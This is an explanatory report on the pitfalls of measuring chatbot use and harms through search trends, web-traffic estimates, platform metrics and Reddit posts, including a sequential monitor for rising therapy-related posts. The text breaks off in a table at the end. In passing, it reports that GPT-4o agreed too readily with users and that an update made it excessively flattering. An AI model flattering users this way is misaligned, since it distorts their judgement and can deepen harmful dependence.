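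Even less is known about how many such searches reach Google Trends. Google says it filters out the vast majority of irregular searches but sometimes leaves them in, because removing them would show the senders that it had identified them. It also excludes the internal searches that its AI Mode and AI Overviews run to answer a question. It does not say whether it counts questions that people type into AI Mode.

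Assertive Media, a marketing agency, suspects that AI-generated queries leak into the data anyway. It points to searches for "seo" (search engine optimisation), which rose almost vertically to a record in 2025 and 2026 after two decades of slow change. Its only evidence is the shape of that curve and similar jumps in other terms, and a real surge of interest could produce the same shape.

Automated searches for a term can raise its score by increasing its share of all searches, while automated searches about other subjects can lower it by increasing the total. Scores for rare phrases are the easiest to distort. If people search for a phrase 1,000 times a week, a single unfiltered program that searches for it 200 times a day adds another 1,400.

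### Searches for "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is an informal name for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is hard to track with search data because the condition seems to be rare and the name is new. In August 2025, the Washington Post's *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) noted that reports using this label had gone viral in recent weeks. A month later, O'Toole (2025) described the term as new in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a message to a mailing list about the history of words. By then, a professor of psychosis studies had told *Wired* that "AI delusional disorder" would be a more accurate name.

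Few people could have searched for the condition by that name before the name spread, so a chart of the phrase would start near zero and jump in 2025 even if the number of cases had been constant for two years. Rescaling makes this worse, because a large peak pushes the scores of all earlier months towards zero.

Most of the people searching are also curious readers rather than patients or their relatives. In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults with 10,000 cases, each case might lead to one search a month by the patient or a relative. If a widely read article prompted 1% of adults to look up the phrase that month, there would be 1,010,000 searches, only 10,000 of them related to actual cases. Doubling the number of cases would raise the total by only about 1%. If cases doubled while public curiosity halved, the total would fall to 520,000, and the problem would appear to be shrinking.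 Even one search per case may be an overestimate, because people with delusions often don't regard themselves as ill.

"ChatGPT addiction" uses older words but has a similar fault. Parents, journalists and students writing essays all have reasons to search for it. According to Hölzl and colleagues, search volume can measure an attitude or behaviour only if the changes in volume come from people who themselves have that attitude or behaviour. For both phrases, the changes more plausibly come from the news. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, a guide to online data in health research, likewise describes Google Trends as a record of public interest rather than of how often a disease occurs.

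Clinical records come closer to counting cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at a medical centre in Tennessee for words related to AI. They then read the notes of those with a psychotic disorder. They judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of all those whose notes were searched. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and set off new ones in only three.

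These records also capture only some cases, since a case counts only if a doctor asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of the 28 cases dated from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too readily with its users. But chatbots were also gaining users, and doctors probably asked about them more often as news coverage grew. The notes span about 40 months and average fewer than one case a month, which is too few to test a monthly score based on search data.

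### What happened with suicide

Suicide provides a better test, because official statistics record the deaths and researchers have compared them with searches for more than 15 years. The early results looked promising but inconsistent. *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates* (Tran, Andel and colleagues, 2017) lists studies from the United States with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, and a British study in which searches accounted for 22% of the variation in suicide rates. But *The Validity of Google Trends Search Volumes for Behavioral Forecasting* reports that one of the American studies, which covered 2004 to 2007, also found a correlation of −0.90 between searches for "suicide" and suicide deaths in the whole population, although the correlation was positive for young people.

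Tran and colleagues suspected that many of these correlations came only from shared trends or seasons, like the one between flu and basketball searches. They fitted a model of each search term's trend and repeating patterns, applied the same model to the suicide figures, and compared what the model left unexplained in each. This tests whether deaths were unexpectedly high around the times when searches were unexpectedly high.

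Tran and colleagues did this for the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They found about as many significant associations as chance alone would produce. The pattern differed between countries and, for some terms, depended on whether the phrase was in quotation marks. Some associations switched from positive to negative when the researchers shifted the comparison by one time step. They concluded that searches were of little use for forecasting suicide rates, probably because most people who search for the subject are not suicidal.

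Researchers may have chosen the wrong search terms. To address this, Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths*, asked 196 people who had used British mental health services and had searched online for suicide-related material what they had typed. The researchers took 36 terms from the answers and compared monthly searches for them from 2011 to 2022 with deaths among patients and in the general population, using methods similar to Tran's.

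Even with better search terms, only 18 of 448 correlations at different time lags were significant, while chance would produce about 22 at the usual 5% threshold. (The abstract gives the 18 as 2.0% of the total, but 18/448 is 4.0%; both are below 5%.) Bojanić and colleagues think some individual results may be meaningful, such as fewer deaths two to three months after more people searched for major suicide prevention charities. But they accept that Google Trends alone cannot predict suicide trends.

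Other recent studies are only slightly more encouraging. *The association between Google Trends suicide-related Internet searches and self-harm hospitalizations* (Khodabandehloo, Lang and colleagues, 2026) found weak positive associations in Canada. *Cross-Correlation Analysis of Monthly Google Search Volume and Suicide in Taiwan, 2012–2022* tested 37 terms at three time lags. Only "pain" and "Taiwan economy" positively predicted suicides in the whole population, and the study suggests that these terms could improve forecasts. But 111 comparisons would produce five or six significant results by chance. An earlier study of Taipei had also found associations for 18 of 37 terms.

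Searches about AI-related mental illness are harder to interpret than searches about suicide, because the words are newer, the cases seem to be fewer, and there is no official monthly count to compare them with. If searches for decades-old suicide terms track well-recorded deaths little better than chance, a chart of searches for "AI psychosis" deserves very little weight as a measure of cases.

### Uses that remain

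Search data work best when an event has a precise date and a specific effect on many people at once. After the solar eclipse of 8 April 2024, American searches about eye pain rose sharply, and Moon and Barlev show that the rise was mainly in places along the eclipse's path. News coverage was national, so it would not easily explain that pattern. A similar comparison might be possible for a sudden change to a popular chatbot, if the change reached some regions before others and led many people to search for help, but not for a slow increase in dependence.

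Broad search measures can also work when narrow phrases don't. Moon and Barlev cite researchers who checked searches for topics such as sadness, stress and fear against British national polls, then used the searches to follow the public's mood during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a measure might pick up a large change in a population's wellbeing, but it couldn't show that AI caused the change.

In either case, the researchers should choose their terms before they look at the outcome, preferably by asking affected people what they type. Weekly or monthly figures are safer than daily ones, and charts with many zeros should be avoided. Downloading the same chart on many days and averaging the results reduces the random error, by a factor of √40 (about 6) with 40 independent samples. Raubenheimer and colleagues got their best estimates this way. However, averaging does not correct for people moving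 their searches to chatbots, or for newspaper readers searching out of curiosity.

Searches for the phrase "AI psychosis" can be used to measure public attention. When reports of chatbot-related delusions rise on a forum or in a clinic, researchers can check whether searches for the phrase rose first. If they did, part of the increase may be due to a larger share of cases being reported rather than to new cases.

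## What happens when a platform changes or closes its data?

A visit to a chatbot's website is a more direct sign of AI use than a search about chatbots. But only the chatbot's owner can count visits exactly. Everyone else relies on estimates, which can change when the firm that produces them revises its methods or the owner redesigns the service.

### How outsiders estimate chatbot use

The OECD estimates that chatbot use in 37 countries rose, on average, from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. The underlying data come from Similarweb, a web analytics company that records the browsing of a panel of millions of people, adds data that some websites share with it, and models the rest. The OECD removed the overlap among each month's "unique visitors" to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then divided the total by the population.

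Similarweb's count of unique visitors is closer to a count of devices than of people. Its *Unique Visitors* page explains that the company gives each device one ID and adds desktop and mobile visitors together without removing duplicates, so someone who opens ChatGPT in a browser on both a laptop and a phone counts twice. Similarweb also offers a deduplicated figure, but this is an estimate from a regression model, according to its *View Deduplicated Audience* page. The OECD mentions removing the overlap between chatbots but not between devices, so its figures may count some people twice.

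The measure entirely leaves out people who use only a chatbot's app, an assistant built into another product, or software that sends requests to a model automatically. Many people use AI in these ways. Salience, a marketing agency, puts Meta AI at more than a billion monthly users inside Meta's own apps.

A shift from browsers to apps would also distort the measured growth rate. Suppose 80% of chatbot users visited by browser at the start of 2025 and 65% at the end. True use would then have nearly doubled, from 22.5% of the population (18/0.80) to 43% (28/0.65), while the browser figures rose by just over half, from 18% to 28%.

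Even a new web address can look like a change in user behaviour. OpenAI moved ChatGPT from openai.com to chatgpt.com in 2024, and Similarweb does not transfer a site's traffic history to a new domain. Charted separately, the data would show ChatGPT losing its users at the old address and a very popular service launching at the new one. The OECD avoided this problem by joining the two series.

The OECD also checked its estimates against other sources. Its average for the last quarter of 2025 was 27% of the population, while Microsoft's was 30%. In a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. Some gap is to be expected, because Eurostat leaves out children and counts people who used it only once in those three months. Across countries, the OECD's estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with Eurostat's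 and 0.78 with Microsoft's. These correlations support the rough ranking of countries but do not test the growth over time.

Similarweb's totals seem to be less reliable than its rankings. *Measuring user interactions with websites* compared Similarweb's figures for 86 websites with those of Google Analytics, which counts visits through code on the site itself. Similarweb reported 439.0 million unique visitors and Google Analytics 834.7 million, and Similarweb's figure was lower for 82 of the sites. (The paper gives the shortfall as 38.7%, but these totals imply 47%.) The two sets of figures were strongly correlated. Google Analytics is also imperfect because it recognises visitors by cookies, small files that a browser stores, so somebody who deletes them looks like a new visitor.

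Outsiders can compare Similarweb's estimates of ChatGPT's users with OpenAI's own figures. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* lists 489 million website visitors in August 2025 and 557 million monthly app users. The combined total must be between 557 million, if every website visitor also used the app, and 1,046 million, if none did. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in early October. DataReportal estimates that ChatGPT has about 1.3 times as many monthly users as weekly users, which implies roughly 1,040 million monthly users. The two sets of figures therefore match only if almost nobody uses both the website and the app, which is hard to believe. Growth between August and October may explain part of the gap. Similarweb may also miss some users, or OpenAI may count some people more than once.

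### Traffic to companion sites

People can easily mistake heavy traffic to a companion site for a sign of dependence. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) used Similarweb to study 110 services that people can use as AI companions. On "mixed-use" sites, which combine purposes such as friendly conversation, flirtation and practical help, visits averaged 6 minutes and users returned an average of 16 times a month. On sites for romantic or sexual chat, the averages were 5 minutes and three times a month. The paper suggests that the mixed-use pattern may indicate a higher risk of addiction.

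Sixteen visits of 6 minutes make 96 minutes a month, or about 3 minutes a day. That average is not alarming, but it could include a small group of very heavy users. If 95 people out of 100 spend 30 minutes a month on a site and the other five spend 22.5 hours each, the average is still 96 minutes. Any dependence would probably be among those five, and the traffic data would not show whether they had tried to cut down or were losing sleep.

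The categories add further uncertainty. Snapchat, for example, is a mixed-use service, a messaging app with a chatbot inside it. Qian and colleagues multiplied its traffic by 0.1765 because about 150 million of its 850 million users had engaged with the chatbot, but this cannot separate visits to the chatbot from visits to read friends' messages. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, they estimated that between 3.4% and 39.8% of use was companion-like, depending on whether they used categories from a study by Anthropic or one by OpenAI. Their free trial account also covered browsers much better than apps.

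### False trends at Wikipedia and Google

In May 2025, page views counted as human on Wikipedia and its sister sites were about 9% higher than a year earlier, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), the public record where the site's engineers traced the cause. Most of the increase came from Brazil, where views had risen by 440%. The count of separate devices there had reached 300 million, though the country has only a little over 210 million people.

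Most of the new readers were programs. They arrived without cookies or a referrer, the information a browser normally passes on about the page a visitor came from. Wikipedia's filter had missed them because it treated any visitor with fewer than 10 page views in a given period as human before it checked anything else. The programs viewed pages in short bursts from many addresses and stayed under that limit.

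The engineers noticed that these visitors kept opening "diff" pages, which compare two versions of an article. Few readers look at these pages, but a program that follows every link will find them. So the engineers listed the IP addresses from which several apparent visitors had requested diffs of the same article within a short time. On an ordinary day in April, removing those addresses cut the supposedly human traffic in their test by 3% to 4%. On 25 May, at the peak, removing them cut it by about 85%, to a level close to April's.

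Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, then recalculated its figures from May onwards. In October 2025 it reported that human page views in recent months had been about 8% lower than a year earlier, and attributed the decline partly to AI-generated answers in search engines. Anyone who had used the first figures to argue that AI was not reducing Wikipedia's readership would have got the direction of the trend wrong.

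The correction did not last. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* (2025) describes another surge, in which views from Vietnam rose by about 260% and views from Hong Kong and the Philippines more than doubled. Much of the Vietnamese traffic came through one internet provider, and scrapers are known to disguise themselves by using that provider's household connections. In January 2026 the engineers were still seeing inflated figures from Vietnam.

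Two overlapping faults affected the data in Search Console, a free Google tool that shows website owners how often their pages appeared in search results (impressions) and how often people clicked on them. During 2025, many owners saw impressions rise while clicks fell. They called this the "Great Decoupling" and mostly blamed AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's results, because people who have read the answer have less reason to click.

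In September 2025 Google removed a setting that let users see up to 100 results on one page, and impressions soon dropped. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact With Google Blocking Bots* (2025) reports that 87.7% of about 320 sites lost impressions in one analyst's sample, and that another analyst found a drop of about 25% across 1,000 sites. The likely explanation is that companies that track search rankings had been using the setting to copy results automatically. Each copied page would have registered impressions for sites ranked so low that people almost never see them. This would explain why many owners saw the drop in desktop searches and why fewer sites now appeared on the third page of results or beyond. Google did not confirm this explanation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Kinda Comments On Search Console Impressions Dip* reports that a spokesperson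 said only that the company did not formally support the setting.

On 3 April 2026 Google disclosed a separate logging error. According to Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console*, the error lasted from 13 May 2025 to 27 April 2026 and affected impressions but not clicks. Site owners had been reading faulty impression figures for nearly 11 months before Google told them. Search Engine Roundtable asked in *GSC Logging Error Yielded Inflated Impressions Since May 2025* (2026) whether the gap between impressions and clicks that many people had blamed on AI would now close.

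The share of impressions that lead to a click is especially misleading when an error inflates impressions. A page with 1,000 clicks and 20,000 impressions has a rate of 5%. If the error raises impressions to 25,000, the rate falls to 4%, although just as many people saw the page and clicked. AI Overviews may still have reduced traffic, because the click counts were sound and clicks did fall on many sites. Site owners who want to measure that effect should use clicks and ignore impressions.

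A redesign can also change what people do without changing what they want. For nine weeks in the spring of 2026, about 25% of American desktop visits from ChatGPT to other websites landed on a homepage, according to Salience's summary of a Similarweb report. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's search on 7 May, and within three weeks the share was nearly 60%. This increase doesn't show that people had lost interest in detailed pages.

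### How to tell a changed instrument from a changed world

The easiest safeguard is a dated log of everything that could alter the data, such as new filters, redesigns and changes of address. People tracking the data should keep their own log, because Google's page lists only problems from the past 3 to 16 months, and its wording can change. Google first wrote that the error in impressions did not affect clicks or other metrics, as Search Engine Roundtable recorded at the time. Google later revised the notice to add that the error also affected click-through rates and average positions.

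When a counting rule changes, the old and new rules should both run on the same data for a while. Suppose the old rule counts 100 visits in June and 110 in July, and a stricter rule introduced in July counts 88. The published series goes from 100 to 88, an apparent fall of 12%. With both July counts, anyone can separate the two causes:

88/100 = (110/100) × (88/110) = 1.10 × 0.80

Visits rose by 10% under the old rule, and the new rule counts 20% fewer visits than the old one. Wikimedia used a similar arrangement after it improved its bot detection in April 2020, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. For more than a year, its main reports still included the newly identified bots in the total so that readers could compare it with earlier years, and gave the stricter count in the notes.

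A single conversion factor can correct an old data series only if the old rule's error was stable. Wikipedia's 2025 filter removed 3% to 4% of the traffic on one day and 85% on another, so no single factor could have corrected the old series. The engineers had to go back to the raw records. Wikimedia normally deletes these after 90 days, so the engineers obtained an extension.

Researchers should also save data vintages, which are copies of a dataset as it stood on particular dates. In July 2024 Similarweb recalculated five years of history with new methods and withdrew the older dataset. Anyone who added later figures to ones saved up to June would have combined two different measures. Without a saved copy of the older data, researchers could not check whether an earlier finding still held after the revision. Similarweb was more careful with a 2026 change to its data on where visitors come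 from. According to its *Marketing Channels Data Upgrade (API)*, customers who download the data in bulk had access to both versions for six months, until 30 November.

Finally, it helps to track negative controls, which are series from the same platform that AI should not affect. If posts about chatbot dependence on a forum rise by 40% while posts about gardening and car repair rise by 35%, the forum has probably grown or changed how it counts posts. Relative to the other topics, posts about chatbot dependence rose by only about 4% (1.40/1.35 − 1). A control helps only if the platform change affects it too. If the forum begins to delete posts about self-harm, the number of gardening posts will not show it.

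An unusual mix of visitors is another warning sign. When the Pew Research Center ranked Wikipedia's most-viewed articles, it dropped pages that received less than 5% of their views from mobile devices, presumably because more of a page's real readers would use phones. It also dropped the article on Cleopatra, whose views were inflated because Google's voice assistant used her as an example query.

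### Sources that closed

All these checks depend on researchers still having access to the data. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access to its programming interface, which let software download posts. Academics had been able to collect up to 10 million posts a month for free, and the new packages for large users reportedly started at $42,000 a month. That year Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive of public Reddit posts that much research had relied on, and later allowed it to reopen only for the site's volunteer moderators. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved researchers at universities and nonprofits, but most newsrooms lost access.

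Twitter ended free access to its data a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers have many years of freely collected posts from before chatbots became popular but only a few months from afterwards. They can buy a smaller sample or move to another platform, but then any difference between the two periods may come from the change of source rather than from AI.

### Rights of access under European law

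In the EU, researchers have a legal right to some of this data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 40(12), researchers, including those at nonprofits, can obtain data that is already publicly accessible on the service. Under Article 40(4), they can obtain internal data if they pass vetting by a national regulator and need the data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, minors and mental well-being.

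Companies have not always cooperated. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Digital Services Act (DSA), including terms that barred researchers from independently collecting public posts. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision, and Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* treats it as a guide to how the Commission interprets the right to public data.

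Access to internal data is newer, because the detailed rules took effect only in late October 2025. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a guide from that autumn, was written for researchers considering an application. By September 2026, at least one group was using the procedure to study AI. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin, was investigating whether AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Website owners had tried to answer much the same question with Search Console's faulty impression counts. Vetted researchers can ask for Google's internal records, but one project can't show how often such requests succeed.

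The law is only beginning to cover chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The extra duties start in January 2027, so researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to obtain data from OpenAI. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. According to Search Engine Journal, this figure is approximate and OpenAI calculated it solely to comply with the DSA, so it would be a poor baseline for measuring a trend.

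It is not yet settled whether researchers will be able to study ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, and could treat ChatGPT's chat function the same way. They also see a case for the opposite reading, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", which may include the chat function. If that argument succeeds, vetted researchers might study, for example, how often users have very long conversations late at night, and whether this changed when OpenAI replaced a model. The right to public data will probably yield much less, because most conversations are private.

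The European Commission designated Reddit on the same day, with the same deadline, according to *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Eligible researchers will therefore regain a legal claim to the kind of public posts that Pushshift used to supply. Specialised companion services will probably remain outside the law. Qian and colleagues estimated that all mixed-use companion sites together had about 13 million unique visitors a month worldwide in early 2025. That figure leaves out most app users, but it is far below the 45 million EU users that a single service needs to be designated.

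A designation can also end. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* reports that the Commission withdrew the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, in May 2025 and the extra duties lapsed four months later. A researcher who needs several years of data from a service near the threshold could lose the right to it partway through the study.

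## Can online posts show that people are becoming dependent on chatbots?

Some people post online about relying on a chatbot. They thank it for getting them through a divorce, or ask how to stop using it. Many of these posts are on Reddit, and researchers can still get them from Arctic Shift, the successor to the Pushshift archive.

Dependence here means that someone either cannot cut down on using a chatbot or copes badly without it, and that other parts of their life suffer. Using a chatbot often or being fond of it isn't enough. A single post can describe all of this convincingly, but showing that dependence is spreading is much harder, because the number of posts can rise for other reasons.

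### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

The longest study of this kind covers r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT did. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected the forum's posts from December 2022 to November 2025. They excluded deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. That left 137,154 posts by 89,346 people, with a median of 107 posts a day. About half of each day's posts come from people who have never posted there before, so a few enthusiasts do not dominate the forum.

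Dai and colleagues derived their topics from the posts instead of starting with a list. An embedding model turned each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned 128 patterns that it could combine to reproduce those lists, using at most four patterns per post. The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to name each pattern, with names such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". They dropped 42 patterns that were vague, rare, or about images and product releases. For each of the remaining 86, they used GPT-4.1 mini to classify every post three times as belonging to the topic or not, and took the majority result. Two simpler ways of grouping the posts produced mostly the same topics.

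To see when a topic became more or less common, they fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases:

share on day t = starting share + sum over releases of (change in slope at the release × days since the release)

They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and called a bend stable if it appeared in at least half of the fits.

Posts about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends bend upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. This bend appeared in 79 of the 100 resamples for therapy and 63 for attachment. The two topics are fairly distinct, with only 364 posts appearing in both the 2,253 about therapy and the 2,926 about attachment. Therapy posts use words like "trauma" and "anxiety",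 while attachment posts use words like "personality" and "friend".

In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai and colleagues found 1,332 posts in which users complained about the new version, the loss of the old one, or missing conversations. Of these, 406 (30.5%) involved emotional use. Only 164 carried the therapy or attachment label. The researchers found the other 242 by searching the complaints in more detail for themes such as grief and companion-like relationships.

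The narrower count of 12% is still high, because the two topics together never made up more than about 7% of all posts. People who used ChatGPT emotionally were therefore overrepresented among those complaining, as one would expect after an update that took away something they valued, but this does not show how many users felt that way. Dai and colleagues contrast the 30.5% with OpenAI's estimate that under 2% of messages concern companionship or emotional matters, but a share of complaints and a share of messages measure different things. In response to the protest, OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

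### Why frequent checking produces false alarms

The rise is easy to see in hindsight. Dai and colleagues also asked whether a monitor could have detected it at the time, which is a harder statistical problem.

Suppose a monitor tracks 100 series, tests each one every week at the usual 5% level, and nothing is really changing. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so in a year the monitor will produce about

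100 × 52 × 0.05 = 260 false alarms

That is five false alarms a week, and its operators would soon stop reading them. Even a single series would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weekly tests were independent.

With 5,200 tests a year, a stricter cut-off of 0.05/5,200, or about 0.00001, keeps the chance of any false alarm in that year below 5%. But this works only if the operators decide in advance how many tests they will run. If they carry on for a second year, or start checking daily, the chance can rise above 5%.

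### A test that stays valid however often one looks

Dai and colleagues' monitor, PuLSE (short for Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), gets around this with a test that works like a series of bets. It takes five steps:

1. Fit a topic model to the posts so far. For the first model, this meant 64 topics from the first 16 weeks.
2. Check every day how well the model reproduces new posts. If its error becomes reliably more than 5% larger than it was at the start, alert the operators and fit a new model to all the data.
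3. Let people choose which topics to track.
4. For each tracked topic, bet every day that its share is more than 5% above its past average.
5. Raise an alert when the winnings pass a set limit.

The bet starts with one imaginary dollar. Each day, the program updates its wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (x − m))

Here, x is the topic's share of that day's posts and m is 1.05 times its past average. The stake, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the program sets it before processing the day's posts. If the topic's underlying share has not risen above m, the bet loses money or breaks even on average, whatever the stake. A gambler in that position has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever turning one dollar into ten, a result known as Ville's inequality. An alert at ten dollars therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 10% or less, however often the operators check.

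When they track several topics, they divide the 10% among the topics, so the limit is 30 dollars with three topics and 640 dollars with 64.

This protection makes detection slower. Suppose m is 5%, the true share jumps to 7% and stays there, and the stake is at its maximum. Wealth then grows by 2% a day, taking 117 days to reach 10 dollars, 172 days to reach 30, and 327 days to reach 640. The method therefore suits slow trends but would be a poor way to notice a sudden crisis.

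### The alert of 29 October 2024

Dai and colleagues replayed three years of posts through the monitor, which replaced its topic model in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. For each of the first three models, the table shows when the topic closest to therapy would have raised an alert if tracking had begun as soon as the model was ready.

| Topic model | Closest topic | One topic tracked | Three tracked | All 64 tracked |
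|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Using ChatGPT as a therapist | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| September 2023 | Medical and psychological advice | 19 December 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| April 2024 | Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |

The 29 October alert came about five and a half months after the release of GPT-4o, and six months before OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. The timing was partly luck. The April 2024 model, which had the clearest therapy topic, was ready only weeks before GPT-4o came out, and the monitor did not replace it for another year. With the September 2023 model and all 64 topics, the alert would have come a month after the withdrawn update.

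The March 2023 model failed completely. It had a topic about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but Dai and colleagues think the topic was too weak or did not match how people later wrote about therapy. The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed detections. Flu Trends had a similar weakness when people with swine flu searched for different words than earlier flu patients had.

People would also have learned less from an alert in October than the paper's abstract suggests. The paper's timeline shows that OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance on GPT-4o in a safety document in August 2024, and it links to a *Washington Post* article about AI therapy dated 25 October, four days before the alert. People already knew that some users treated ChatGPT as a therapist, and the alert would have added evidence that the number of posts about it was growing.

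### How well the claims hold up

The line could bend only on the listed release dates. The listed dates on either side of 13 May 2024 were 10 January and 30 July, so a rise that began in April or early June would probably have shown up as a bend on 13 May. OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account on 1 April and introduced a memory feature on 29 April, and either change could have encouraged more personal conversations. The resampling shows that 13 May fits better than the other 11 listed dates, but not whether it fits better than dates that weren't on the list. Dai and colleagues say they make no formal causal claim.

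The therapy topic was chosen with hindsight in 2026, when its importance was already clear. An operator in 2024 might have chosen a different topic. Tracking all 64 topics removes that advantage and delays the alert by only seven weeks, to 17 December. But the operator would also have received alerts about other topics. With the September 2023 model, for example, "gratitude toward ChatGPT" would have triggered one in early January 2025. An alert requires only a 5% rise above the past average, which many topics will eventually reach. These alerts would not count as false alarms in the statistical sense, but someone would still have to decide which of them mattered.

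The replay also used data and a model that nobody had in 2024. The researchers filtered and weighted the posts using comment and vote counts that they had updated in January 2026. They named the topics with GPT-4.1 mini, which came out in April 2025. Neither problem seems likely to have changed the result much, but a live test would settle it. Dai and colleagues now run one on a public website that they update daily.

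The mix of posts on a forum depends partly on what people think is worth posting. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% of the forum to 1.6%, but hardly anyone believes that people stopped using ChatGPT to write code. It had become routine, or programmers had moved to specialist forums. Similarly, therapy posts could have become more common because people who used ChatGPT for therapy became more likely to post about it, even if their number didn't grow. News coverage probably contributed later on, especially in 2025, but it explains the rise in mid-2024 less well because there was much less coverage then.

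A topic's share of posts can change even when the number of posts about it doesn't. If 5 posts in 100 are about therapy and the other 95 fall to 70, therapy's share rises from 5% to 6.7% (5 of 75). *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports something similar in a forum for people with AI companions. When GPT-5 came out, posts reacting to model changes jumped, while the shares for creative work and relationship experiences declined. Members may have been just as fond of their companions as before.

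Dai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that the total number of posts did not follow the trends they found. The size of the increase is a better defence. If the number of therapy posts had stayed constant, the forum's total would have had to fall by 77% for their share to rise from 0.7% to 3.0%. A smaller fall could explain part of the rise, and publishing the monthly counts next to the shares would show how much.

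Reddit's users are not typical of the general population, and only a small share of them post about ChatGPT. The forum also had few therapy posts, about two a day over the three years.

The increase still looks real. It is large, it appears in several related topics, and for therapy and attachment it remains significant after a correction for testing 86 topics. It probably began in the spring or summer of 2024, and GPT-4o is a plausible cause. But the increase is in the share of posts about emotional use, and many of those posts are happy. A fifth of the therapy posts also told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

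### When a companion app goes down

An outage can show how much people rely on a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied posts on r/CharacterAI, a Reddit forum with about 2.5 million users for Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but this rose to about 1,000 during an outage on 10 June. Many of the posts were negative. Users described what they regarded as withdrawal, including anxiety, depression and restlessness, and some mentioned lost sleep or neglected responsibilities.

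The size of the surge in posts when a chatbot goes down is weak evidence of dependence, because people post about outages of all kinds. *On viewing SpaceX Starlink through the Social Media Lens* (2023) found that Reddit users in 14 countries reported an outage of Starlink, a satellite internet service, and that the day had one of the largest peaks of strong feeling in its data. *Determining the Scale of Impact from Denial-of-Service Attacks in Real Time* (2019) uses customers' tweets to estimate how badly an attack has disrupted a company such as Bank of America. This works because customers complain in proportion to the disruption, even though few are emotionally attached to their bank.

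Social media is a closer comparison. When Facebook and Meta's other services failed for six hours in October 2021, users flooded Twitter with angry posts and jokes, according to the Institute for Computational and Data Sciences' *Outage outrage*. The researchers spoke of dependency, but they compared social media to gas and electricity. For *No social media for six hours?*, Eitan and Gazit surveyed 571 adults over the next two days and found varying levels of stress. An outage of an online game would probably produce a similar flood of posts, since its players would suddenly have free time and something to complain about together.

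The reports of withdrawal are more informative than the surge, but AISI does not say how many there were. The full report mentions "large numbers of posts", while AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* refers only to "some" users. If, for example, 50 of the 1,000 posts in the peak hour described withdrawal, that would be 5% of the posts and, assuming each came from a different person, 0.002% of the forum's users. Some of those posts would also be jokes, because people say they are "having withdrawals" from television series and crisps.

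A fairer test would compare posts on r/CharacterAI during an outage with posts on a popular online game's forum during an outage of similar length. Researchers who did not know which forum a post came from could count descriptions of panic, lost sleep or failed attempts to quit. If these were much more common among the Character.AI users, annoyance at the outage alone could not explain the difference.

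### Annoyance, attachment and dependence

Three different reactions can produce an unhappy post during an outage, and they call for different evidence.

| Reaction | What it means | What a post might describe | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
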